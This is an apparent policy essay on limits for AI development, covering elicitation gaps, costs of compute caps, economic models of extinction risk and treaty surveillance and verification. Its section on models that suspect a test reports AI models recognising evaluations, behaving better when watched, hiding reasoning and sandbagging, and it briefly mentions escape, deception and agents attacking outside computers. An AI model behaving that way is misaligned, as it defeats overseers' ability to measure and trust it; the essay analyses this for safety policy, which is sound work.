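Every capability limit depends on tests, but a test shows only what a model did with one set of instructions and tools. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between that result and what the model could do with better prompting, better tools or further training.

Improvements made after training can use up much or all of a safety margin. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving finished models in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of the techniques improved results on the relevant test as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model that appeared to be at a tenth of the danger level could therefore reach half that level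 after a fivefold improvement, or twice that level after a twentyfold one.

In the virus test, the model that solved 24% of 400 problems passed because its upper bound was 28%, below the threshold of 30%. If a user later found instructions that improved its results by a quarter, its average alone would reach the threshold. The confidence interval did not account for this, because the developer had calculated it for the weaker instructions.

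Developers can narrow the gap by testing their models as hard as an attacker would. The EU Code helps by requiring them to give enough independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and to its written reasoning if it has any. Models similar to or safer than one already judged safe are exempt. A tester who sees only refusals learns about the safeguards but very little about what the model can do. Testers can't try tools that haven't been invented yet, so some of the margin always has to cover later discoveries.

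### Models that suspect a test

A capable model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers want.

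A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that suspicion, and it might behave well for other reasons. But the effect on a safety margin could be severe. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, the developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of the cases and always behaves well when it does. Then only 20 of the 500 tests are informative, and the upper bound rises to 14%.

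Some evidence suggests that test results look better when a model suspects it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

Testers often judge whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The Institute found that this method is becoming less reliable because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. If a future model mentions tests in only 10% of cases, it might be less suspicious than Mythos 5.2, or it might write less down. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as their loss falls, so the measurements are likely to be least reliable near the level where he would set a limit.

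A model could also do badly on purpose if it suspects it is being tested for dangerous abilities. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, and further training can often expose it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. Training the models on a few good examples of the task was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. These models were not actively resisting, however, and one that was might be harder to unlock.

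A model has less reason to fake a poor perplexity score, because developers measure perplexity before the reinforcement learning that trains the model to pursue goals. But measuring it that early is also why GPT-4o and o3 get almost identical scores.

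## What do strict limits cost in innovation and lost benefits?

A wider margin forbids more work that would have been harmless, whether negotiators state the limit in computation or in abilities. There are four kinds of loss, and they do not all grow with the margin in the same way.

A fixed cap on computation delays some benefits. If methods keep improving, developers eventually achieve below the cap what a larger training run would have achieved sooner. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, each tenfold increase in the safety margin delays that ability by 2.1 years.

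Other benefits are lost permanently, as when a patient dies before a cure is available or a company closes before it has a product. This loss depends more on how long governments keep the limit than on the size of the safety margin.

A limit also burdens developers who pose no danger. Small training runs are more common than large ones, so lowering the limit burdens more of these developers.

Countries that obey the limit give an advantage to any that don't. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A wide margin makes cheating more tempting, because a country that cheats can advance further before reaching the danger level. With a hundredfold margin and threefold progress a year, it could gain a head start of about four years.

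### Counting the harmless developers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed limits on training computation. It estimates the total computing power available for AI, then divides the share used for training among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts with 90% confidence that, by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because the paper's database includes only notable models.

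By these figures, lowering a limit tenfold roughly doubles the number of models it covers. MIRI's counts for 2025 fit this pattern, with about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 50 to 100 above 10^24. So for limits this high, the number of developers affected grows much more slowly than the safety margin.

Lower limits affect people with much less money. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed needs about 700,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's cap. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that run costs about $1.75 million, which many start-ups could afford. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, costs about $17,500, which a university research group could afford.

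A fixed compute threshold can come to cover more models than intended. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code had assumed that only "about 5-15 providers" would have to follow it, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced, and asked the European Commission to raise it, add other criteria or let developers quickly contest their classification.

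One provider can have many models, so 300 models do not imply 300 regulated companies. But the extra models still take up inspectors' time. The chairs wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If Kumar and Manning's upper figure is right, that would be one official for every three models, including many that need little scrutiny. Rules that cover too many models can therefore make inspectors more likely to miss a dangerous one.

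A limit can be worth having even if most of the models above it are harmless. Suppose it covers 300 models, only one of which would have caused a catastrophe. The other 299 are restricted unnecessarily, but preventing the catastrophe may still justify the limit. That depends on how heavily the limit burdens each developer, and a ban is a far heavier burden than a duty to test and report.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

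No country has enforced a strict AI limit long enough to measure its effect on innovation. The best-studied comparable rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has restricted how organisations collect and use personal data.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved launches of new ones. It also estimates, using a model of the app market, that GDPR reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. The model assumes that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches mean fewer successful apps.

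The law affected nearly every app at once, so Janssen and colleagues had no good comparison group, and other changes to Google's store may explain part of the fall. Their estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

A 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman did have a comparison group. It compared venture capital investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. The number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. These are short-run effects, and they overstate the loss to the world if some investors moved their money to America. Under a global limit, investors would have no unregulated country to move their money to, so it would go to permitted kinds of AI or leave the field.

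GDPR applied to millions of small developers, whereas a cap at 10^24 FLOP would directly affect perhaps a few hundred. MIRI's monitoring rule is more like GDPR. A start-up that had to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve a $17,500 experiment might well choose another business. The GDPR studies make this plausible, but they don't show how many AI start-ups would give up.

### The case against precaution

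Opponents of strict limits think losses like these are only the visible ones. Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, has argued since his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that if governments base policy on worst cases, the best cases never happen. In a 2023 R Street paper, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he called a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work. He considered bans and pauses largely futile because countries would not give up abilities their adversaries were developing. He preferred continuous communication and cooperation between governments, developers and professional bodies.

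The economist James Broughel, who also opposes slowing AI, has tried to estimate how many deaths regulation causes by making people poorer. People with less money buy less medical care and fewer safe products. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), which he wrote with Kip Viscusi, estimates that every $109 million or so of regulatory cost leads to one expected death. At that rate, an AI limit that cost $1 trillion a year would lead to about 9,200 expected deaths a year. The estimate comes from American data, and the number could be higher in poor countries.

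Those deaths would be a serious loss, but supporters of limits want to reduce a much larger risk. A 0.1% chance of human extinction amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Opponents' stronger argument is that limits could delay the cures that AI might bring. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent even a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about six million more deaths.

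Amodei also expects AI to greatly speed up economic growth, and warns that refusing to build it may leave it to authoritarian governments. Opponents of strict limits have some evidence, from Peltzman's study of drug regulation and from the cost of nuclear plants, that regulators can underestimate lost benefits for decades.

But a year's delay might also save lives. Even if AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths that year, the delay would lead to about six million deaths, or about 0.08% of the world's population. It would therefore save more people alive today than it killed if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points. If delay merely moves the same work to a less careful country, as Thierer expects, those six million people could die without anyone being saved.

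### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or about six times the annual consumption per person of about $40,000. Running AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of a life worth six times as much, which equals 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger, so people should carry on. But as they grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

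How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is one, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is two, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With a *γ* of one, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer. The chance of extinction by then is

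1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

With a *γ* of two, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, whatever their *γ*, because they would lose 12% to gain 10%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. It also allows AI to lengthen lives by cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that people should accept.

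| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is two, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. On the model's scale, well-being is six today and cannot exceed seven, however rich people become. A rise from six to seven would justify a one in seven risk of extinction if the alternative were stagnation. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that rise anyway, so the acceptable risk is one in 14, or 7.1%.

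Longer lives do not lose value in this way, so they raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Amodei's past estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong is between the two. If he meant extinction, then on his estimate someone with a *γ* of two should reject AI that only makes people richer but accept AI that also doubles their life expectancy. The argument therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

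The bell curve used earlier for the unknown danger level can turn these cutoffs into safety margins. Suppose its spread is one power of ten and that crossing the danger level kills everyone. Accepting a 4.9% risk then means setting the limit about 45 times below the central estimate, and accepting 29% means setting it less than four times below. Those are the narrowest margins worth accepting if the choice is all or nothing. A government free to choose any limit would usually do better with a wider margin.

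Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, since survivors can rebuild and have children. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in his model. With infinite consumption and a *γ* of two, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it, because every later generation also lives longer.

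That last result depends on the choice being now or never. If people could wait for safer AI and then get the same longer lives, later generations would lose very little from the delay but everything from extinction. Jones mentions this possibility but leaves it out of his calculations. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

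### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of extinction, treats the timing of superintelligence as the main question. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work.

He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

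(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk is 33%. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk, because people could instead wait while researchers make the technology safer.

His timing model weighs that improvement against deaths during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

*λP* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

Here *P* is the current risk of a fatal launch, and *λ* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ afterwards. The left side is the risk removed by waiting, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying during the wait in cases where a launch would have succeeded. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, which gives these waiting times.

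| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait disappears. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait.

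His assumption about deaths overstates the harm of short delays. He assumes a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rates differ because deaths are concentrated among the old, while most people are young. Using 0.75% in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The true figure is slightly lower, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

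Leaving out future generations has a similarly large effect. A reader replying to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the same example for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to protect those generations. The wait again rose from eight months to 11 years. Under Bostrom's formula for safety progress, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

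In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that most people would reject such a gamble and that Bostrom does not mention asking for their consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to similar criticism that people can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. But consent matters to the size of a safety margin, because a company that launches early imposes the risk on people who would have waited.

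Another reader complained that Bostrom had not estimated the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom did calculate that a large fall in the death rate would make longer delays worthwhile, but did not estimate how likely that was. Weaker AI might speed up research on ageing, in which case a limit that allowed medical AI but held back superintelligence would make waiting less harmful.

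### What a delay would be used for

A delay is useful only if researchers learn from it. Bostrom expects them to learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself before its release. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. He would therefore develop AI quickly and pause just before using it widely.

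Amodei also wants time to study strong models, but he would slow development earlier, before they reach critical abilities.

MIRI objects to a late pause because the system might escape or deceive its developers while they study it. If merely having the system is dangerous, the limit has to stop people from building it. This objection is hard to dismiss because AI agents attacked outside computers during the Hugging Face incident.

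Bostrom also warns that a pause can fail in ways his model omits. Computer chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden, dangerous leap when it ends. A global ban might also become permanent. MIRI tries to prevent the leap by restricting research and chips as well as training, but those restrictions would make it harder to gather the evidence needed to lift the ban.

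### How much of today's benefit a cap would remove

MIRI responds to worries about lost benefits by saying that people could keep using existing AI. Without this exemption, people would lose most of what AI now does for them, because nearly all the leading models, and even some freely downloadable ones, exceed MIRI's proposed cap.

With the exemption, they would lose mainly future improvements. Developers could still update old models within the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. The limit would therefore allow an update on

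10^23 ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 450 billion tokens,

which is about 3% of the text used in its original training. That is probably enough to add recent news and scientific papers, but a model ten times larger could read only a tenth as much. Companies could also use chips freed from large training runs to serve more users.

The improvements lost could still be very valuable. A treaty signed in November 2025, when MIRI published its draft, would have prevented OpenAI from training the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. It would probably also have prevented some of the more capable agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026. Governments could not have known which of these they were giving up.

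Some medical benefits would arrive slowly even without a cap. Bostrom expects systems just short of human-level general ability to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most patients. During the first years of a cap, doctors and researchers could still test ideas that existing models had helped them find. The loss to medicine would grow later, as they ran out of ideas from those models.

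## How much surveillance does a reliable limit need, and what does it do to privacy and liberty?

A limit deprives people of privacy as well as medicines and products. How widely inspectors must look depends on the smallest computer someone could use to break the limit. If breaking it takes a huge data centre, inspectors can visit a list of known buildings, but if a home computer is enough, they would have to monitor homes.

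### What inspectors would collect

The table lists the main checks in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| What inspectors check | What the draft requires | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Tracking of every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips | Chip makers, sellers and owners |
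| Location of data centres | A register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days | Cluster owners |
| Use of the chips | Declared workloads, inspectors, cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic | Data-centre operators and their customers |
| Training code and data | Full access before any run above 10^22 FLOP | Developers, and anyone whose records are in the data |
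| Researchers | Interviews, tracking of employment, and auditors inside some organisations | People who have done restricted research or work in neighbouring fields |

New chips are the easiest to track. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors who count the processors leaving those factories learn almost nothing about any private person.

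Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments with sales records and search powers should do better. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect that finding the smallest clusters will take up to two years, although their treaty text allows only 120 days for a complete register.

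Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. They cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software combining several signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Each error gives inspectors a reason to look more closely, so unreliable external monitoring leads to more intrusive inspection.

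MIRI made the approval of training runs more intrusive when it revised its draft. In the earlier version, from If Anyone Builds It, an international agency reviewed each run, which was approved if the agency neither objected nor asked for more time within 30 days. The agency kept what it learned confidential unless it found a violation. In the later version, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve each run, with no deadline, and both governments receive information about declared runs. Inspectors may not take data out of the building, but a Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a mid-sized model on patient records would still need two foreign governments to agree, unless it qualified for an exemption.

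A country that suspects a hidden site can request a *challenge inspection*. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the request, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. That is enough to check a few suspicious data centres, but at that rate checking 1,000 small buildings in one country would take 50 years. The later draft also requires the United States and China to agree to every challenge inspection, whereas the earlier one required only a majority vote. Either country can therefore block an inspection on its own territory. This makes the treaty less reliable against the two countries most able to break it, though perhaps neither would sign without a veto.

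### Why a wider margin needs closer surveillance

Lowering a limit widens the safety margin, but it also means that a smaller computer can break the rule. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues that a global cap would not need "privacy-shattering surveillance". A handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and chips could report how much computing they had done without giving anyone access to data or models.

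But Aguirre would set his cap at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A secret project running its chips at 40% of maximum speed would need about 80,000 H100s for a year to reach Aguirre's cap and only about 80 to reach MIRI's. Satellites can reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so they could find the larger cluster but probably not the smaller one. Aguirre's plan is less intrusive largely because its margin is much narrower.

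To find small clusters, investigators have to watch people more than buildings, because 80 H100s use only about as much electricity as 80 average American homes. For clusters of around 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, interviews, informants, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. These methods can work, but they intrude on the privacy of many more people than satellite photographs of warehouses do.

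Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as training methods improve and the permitted cluster size shrinks, the search for hidden clusters will fail first, while inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones. If tracking works perfectly, governments need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But each later cut in the permitted cluster size would outlaw some clusters that had been legal, and governments would have to search again.

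Surveillance also has to keep up with growing computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that cooperate only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. As computing power grows during a pause, a secret project catches up with the frozen state of the art sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's calculations, verified safety research by both countries extends cooperation to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. In this model, cheaper monitoring therefore prolongs a treaty only by months.

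*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban imposed now would be no more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons. But it concedes that if chips and methods keep improving, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which MIRI thinks would be wrong and perhaps impossible. MIRI wants to stop that improvement, which means restricting research.

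### Bans on research and publication

MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient AI chips and better training methods. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. In 1979 the government invoked this "born secret" doctrine to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge temporarily blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would seriously infringe free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. Supporters of strict AI limits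 similarly argue that missing a dangerous project would be worse than restricting a harmless one.

The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, and *The Progressive* published its article. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would face the same legal doubt. It would also face the same practical problem, since a court cannot make an idea secret again after several people have worked it out.

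Research bans can also suppress useful work. Scher and colleagues cite US controls on encryption as a precedent, but those controls also show the risk of overreach. The United States controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996, and people now depend on it whenever they shop or bank online.

A ban on AI research would be hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations in two leading models. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", so inspectors would have to focus on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills. He lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, reviews of papers before publication, monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal phones, and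 lie detectors.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If so, the law alone might achieve most of the slowdown, and the most intrusive monitoring would add relatively little. But the remaining researchers would be the most determined ones, and a few of them could be enough to make a dangerous discovery.

AI systems now do some of this research, so inspectors would also have to check what people ask AI to do. Scher suggests software that would scan prompts and answers on all monitored chips and pass only suspicious cases to a human. AI companies already scan conversations for some kinds of misuse. Still, this would be the most intrusive check for most people, because they do not own H100s or train models, but many discuss their health, work and marriages with a chatbot.

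### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for much wider surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been helpful or mixed, but a "black ball" would by default destroy any civilisation that drew it. He imagined that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. A few people among billions would have used it, and cities could not have survived.

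Bostrom argued that the world is vulnerable to such an invention for three reasons: governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that someone will want to cause destruction. If the invention is cheap and easy to use, arresting people after they use it would be too late, so governments would have to detect preparations and intervene.

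Bostrom described an extreme version, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would watch for signs of danger and alert human officers. He calculated that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He did not recommend building it now, and he warned that it could support tyranny. But he argued that if an invention lets almost anyone destroy civilisation, a world without such surveillance will probably not survive.

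The economist Bryan Caplan had already described the main danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past dictatorships lost power partly because they had foreign rivals and their leaders died. A world government with modern surveillance would have no foreign rivals. Caplan thought there was a 5% chance that such a totalitarian state would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. If he is right, panoptic surveillance could itself cause an irreversible catastrophe.

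In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the assumption that dangerous technologies will keep arriving whatever people decide. If a society can choose not to develop a dangerous technology, it does not have to watch every citizen to prevent its misuse. MIRI's plan relies on that choice, restricting the work of thousands of researchers so that governments never have to monitor billions of home computers. If the research ban fails, though, governments will again face the problem Bostrom described, that preventing catastrophe could require monitoring everyone.

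### Does uncontrolled AI concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that uncontrolled development threatens freedom more. If a company learned to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivalled economic and military power, with minimal public oversight. A treaty would give society time to create institutions that could prevent this.

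The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is both achievable and controllable. But MIRI doubts that anyone could control it with present methods. If no one could, the few people who built it would lose power along with everyone else, and the case for the treaty would depend on preventing extinction. If AI turned out to be much weaker than people feared, governments would have built the surveillance system for little benefit.

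In its reply, MIRI also compares the treaty only with development that governments barely control. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each AI company would make a secret seizure of power harder too, with far less surveillance than the treaty. It would do less than the treaty to stop a hidden government project, but anyone judging the treaty's effect on liberty should also compare the treaty with plans like his.

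The longer a treaty lasts, the more likely it is that abuse will begin at some point. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year that some government will turn the treaty's powers against its own people. The chance is about 5% over five years, but 26% over 30 years. A safeguard that is good enough for a short pause could therefore be inadequate for the kind of halt MIRI wants to be ready for, which would last decades. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date.

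The risk also differs between measures. A secret police force has little use for a register of chip serial numbers, but it could use records of researchers' jobs and contacts, or a system that scans everyone's conversations with AI. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher's home government may watch interviews by foreign inspectors to guard against misconduct. In a dictatorship, the government observer's presence could frighten the researcher into silence.

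MIRI's draft also allows devices that would let the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, switch off chips remotely. Ansari thinks many countries would not accept one body having that power. Several proposals would require multiple governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

MIRI's reply is therefore a good defence of controls on chips, which add little to a government's power over its citizens, but a much weaker defence of monitoring researchers and conversations for decades.

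### Which measures are proportionate?

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere judge restrictions on rights by *proportionality*. A restriction must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well. It must be balanced, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to people's rights.

A register of data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents passes easily. It is suitable because, by MIRI's estimate, a cluster of that size could exceed the training cap in little more than a day. It is necessary because satellite images can reveal the building but not the number of chips inside or who controls them. It is balanced because it affects only a few wealthy organisations, many of which already advertise their data centres.

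Tracking where researchers go is much harder to justify. The earlier treaty from If Anyone Builds It listed monitoring of the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted research or in neighbouring fields. Location is weak evidence of forbidden research, because researchers can use remote computers from anywhere. Suppose inspectors track 20,000 people, 20 of whom are breaking the ban, and their system flags 80% of the violators and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 violators and 999 innocent people.

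Tracking people's movements also fails the necessity test if rewards for whistleblowers would work as well. Scher notes that an American programme for reporting financial crimes offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and one of the most effective ways to find secret projects. MIRI's later draft keeps employment monitoring but no longer mentions whereabouts.

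Supporters of tracking could answer that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the privacy of 20,000 people. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any measure, so the balancing step is nearly useless when the stakes are this high. Courts would have to rely on the other two steps and demand evidence that a measure works and that no milder measure would.

Another objection to a treaty that monitored every home computer is that it would cover people with no connection to serious crime. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications, partly for this reason.

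### Checking a workload without reading it

Researchers are trying to design checks that would reveal whether a data centre is following the rules but nothing else about its work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would handle all data entering and leaving a declared data centre and calculate a *hash* of each record, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the original record can calculate the same hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the record from the hash.

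The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the original records. Later the inspector would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would send the corresponding records to a sealed facility. The facility would rerun the declared work and report to the inspector whether the results matched. Because the operator could watch everything the device sent to the inspector, each side could check the other without trusting the same computer chip.

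Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector tests *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 tests, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000. If only one in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%, so before choosing the sample size, inspectors have to decide how small a violation would matter.

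When inspectors rerun the work, large numbers of chips working together can produce slightly different results each time, even if the operator is honest. *OVIG* (2026) describes a way to check training that accepts small numerical differences up to a measured boundary. Inspectors may miss cheating if they set that boundary too wide, and they will accuse honest developers if they set it too narrow.

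Another cryptographic tool, the *zero-knowledge proof*, shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP and used only permitted data, while keeping the data and the model secret. But Ansari cites research that found such proofs too inefficient for training runs of this scale.

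Chips could also count their own operations and record any attempt to tamper with them. Ansari argues that the chips would not need to be unbreakable, because inspectors could see when someone had tampered with one, as they can with seals on nuclear material. The H100 already has security features that designers could build on, but they do not yet protect work spread across many chips.

| Method | What it would tell inspectors | Readiness in 2026 |
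|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are present and how the operator is using them | Usable now |
| Measuring the chips' electric current | Whether activity fits the declared workload | Researchers have taken measurements from a real chip |
| Hashes and sealed reruns | Whether sampled records are honest | A design, with no working device yet |
| Proof of training | Whether the developer followed the declared process | Needs research and development |
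| Counters built into chips | How much computation a chip has done | 18 months to four years of development, then about four more for wide use |

The measurements of electric current come from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Its tests on an Nvidia H200 included training hidden within declared use of a finished model. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use, although Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting old chips would be faster. A treaty signed soon would therefore need human inspectors inside data centres for its first years, which would mean a loss of privacy.

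None of these methods can find an undeclared data centre or show that an accurately reported workload is harmless. An operator could truthfully report that its chips were answering users' questions while some of those users were asking for help with forbidden research. To detect that, software would still have to examine the conversations, even if it did so inside a sealed facility.

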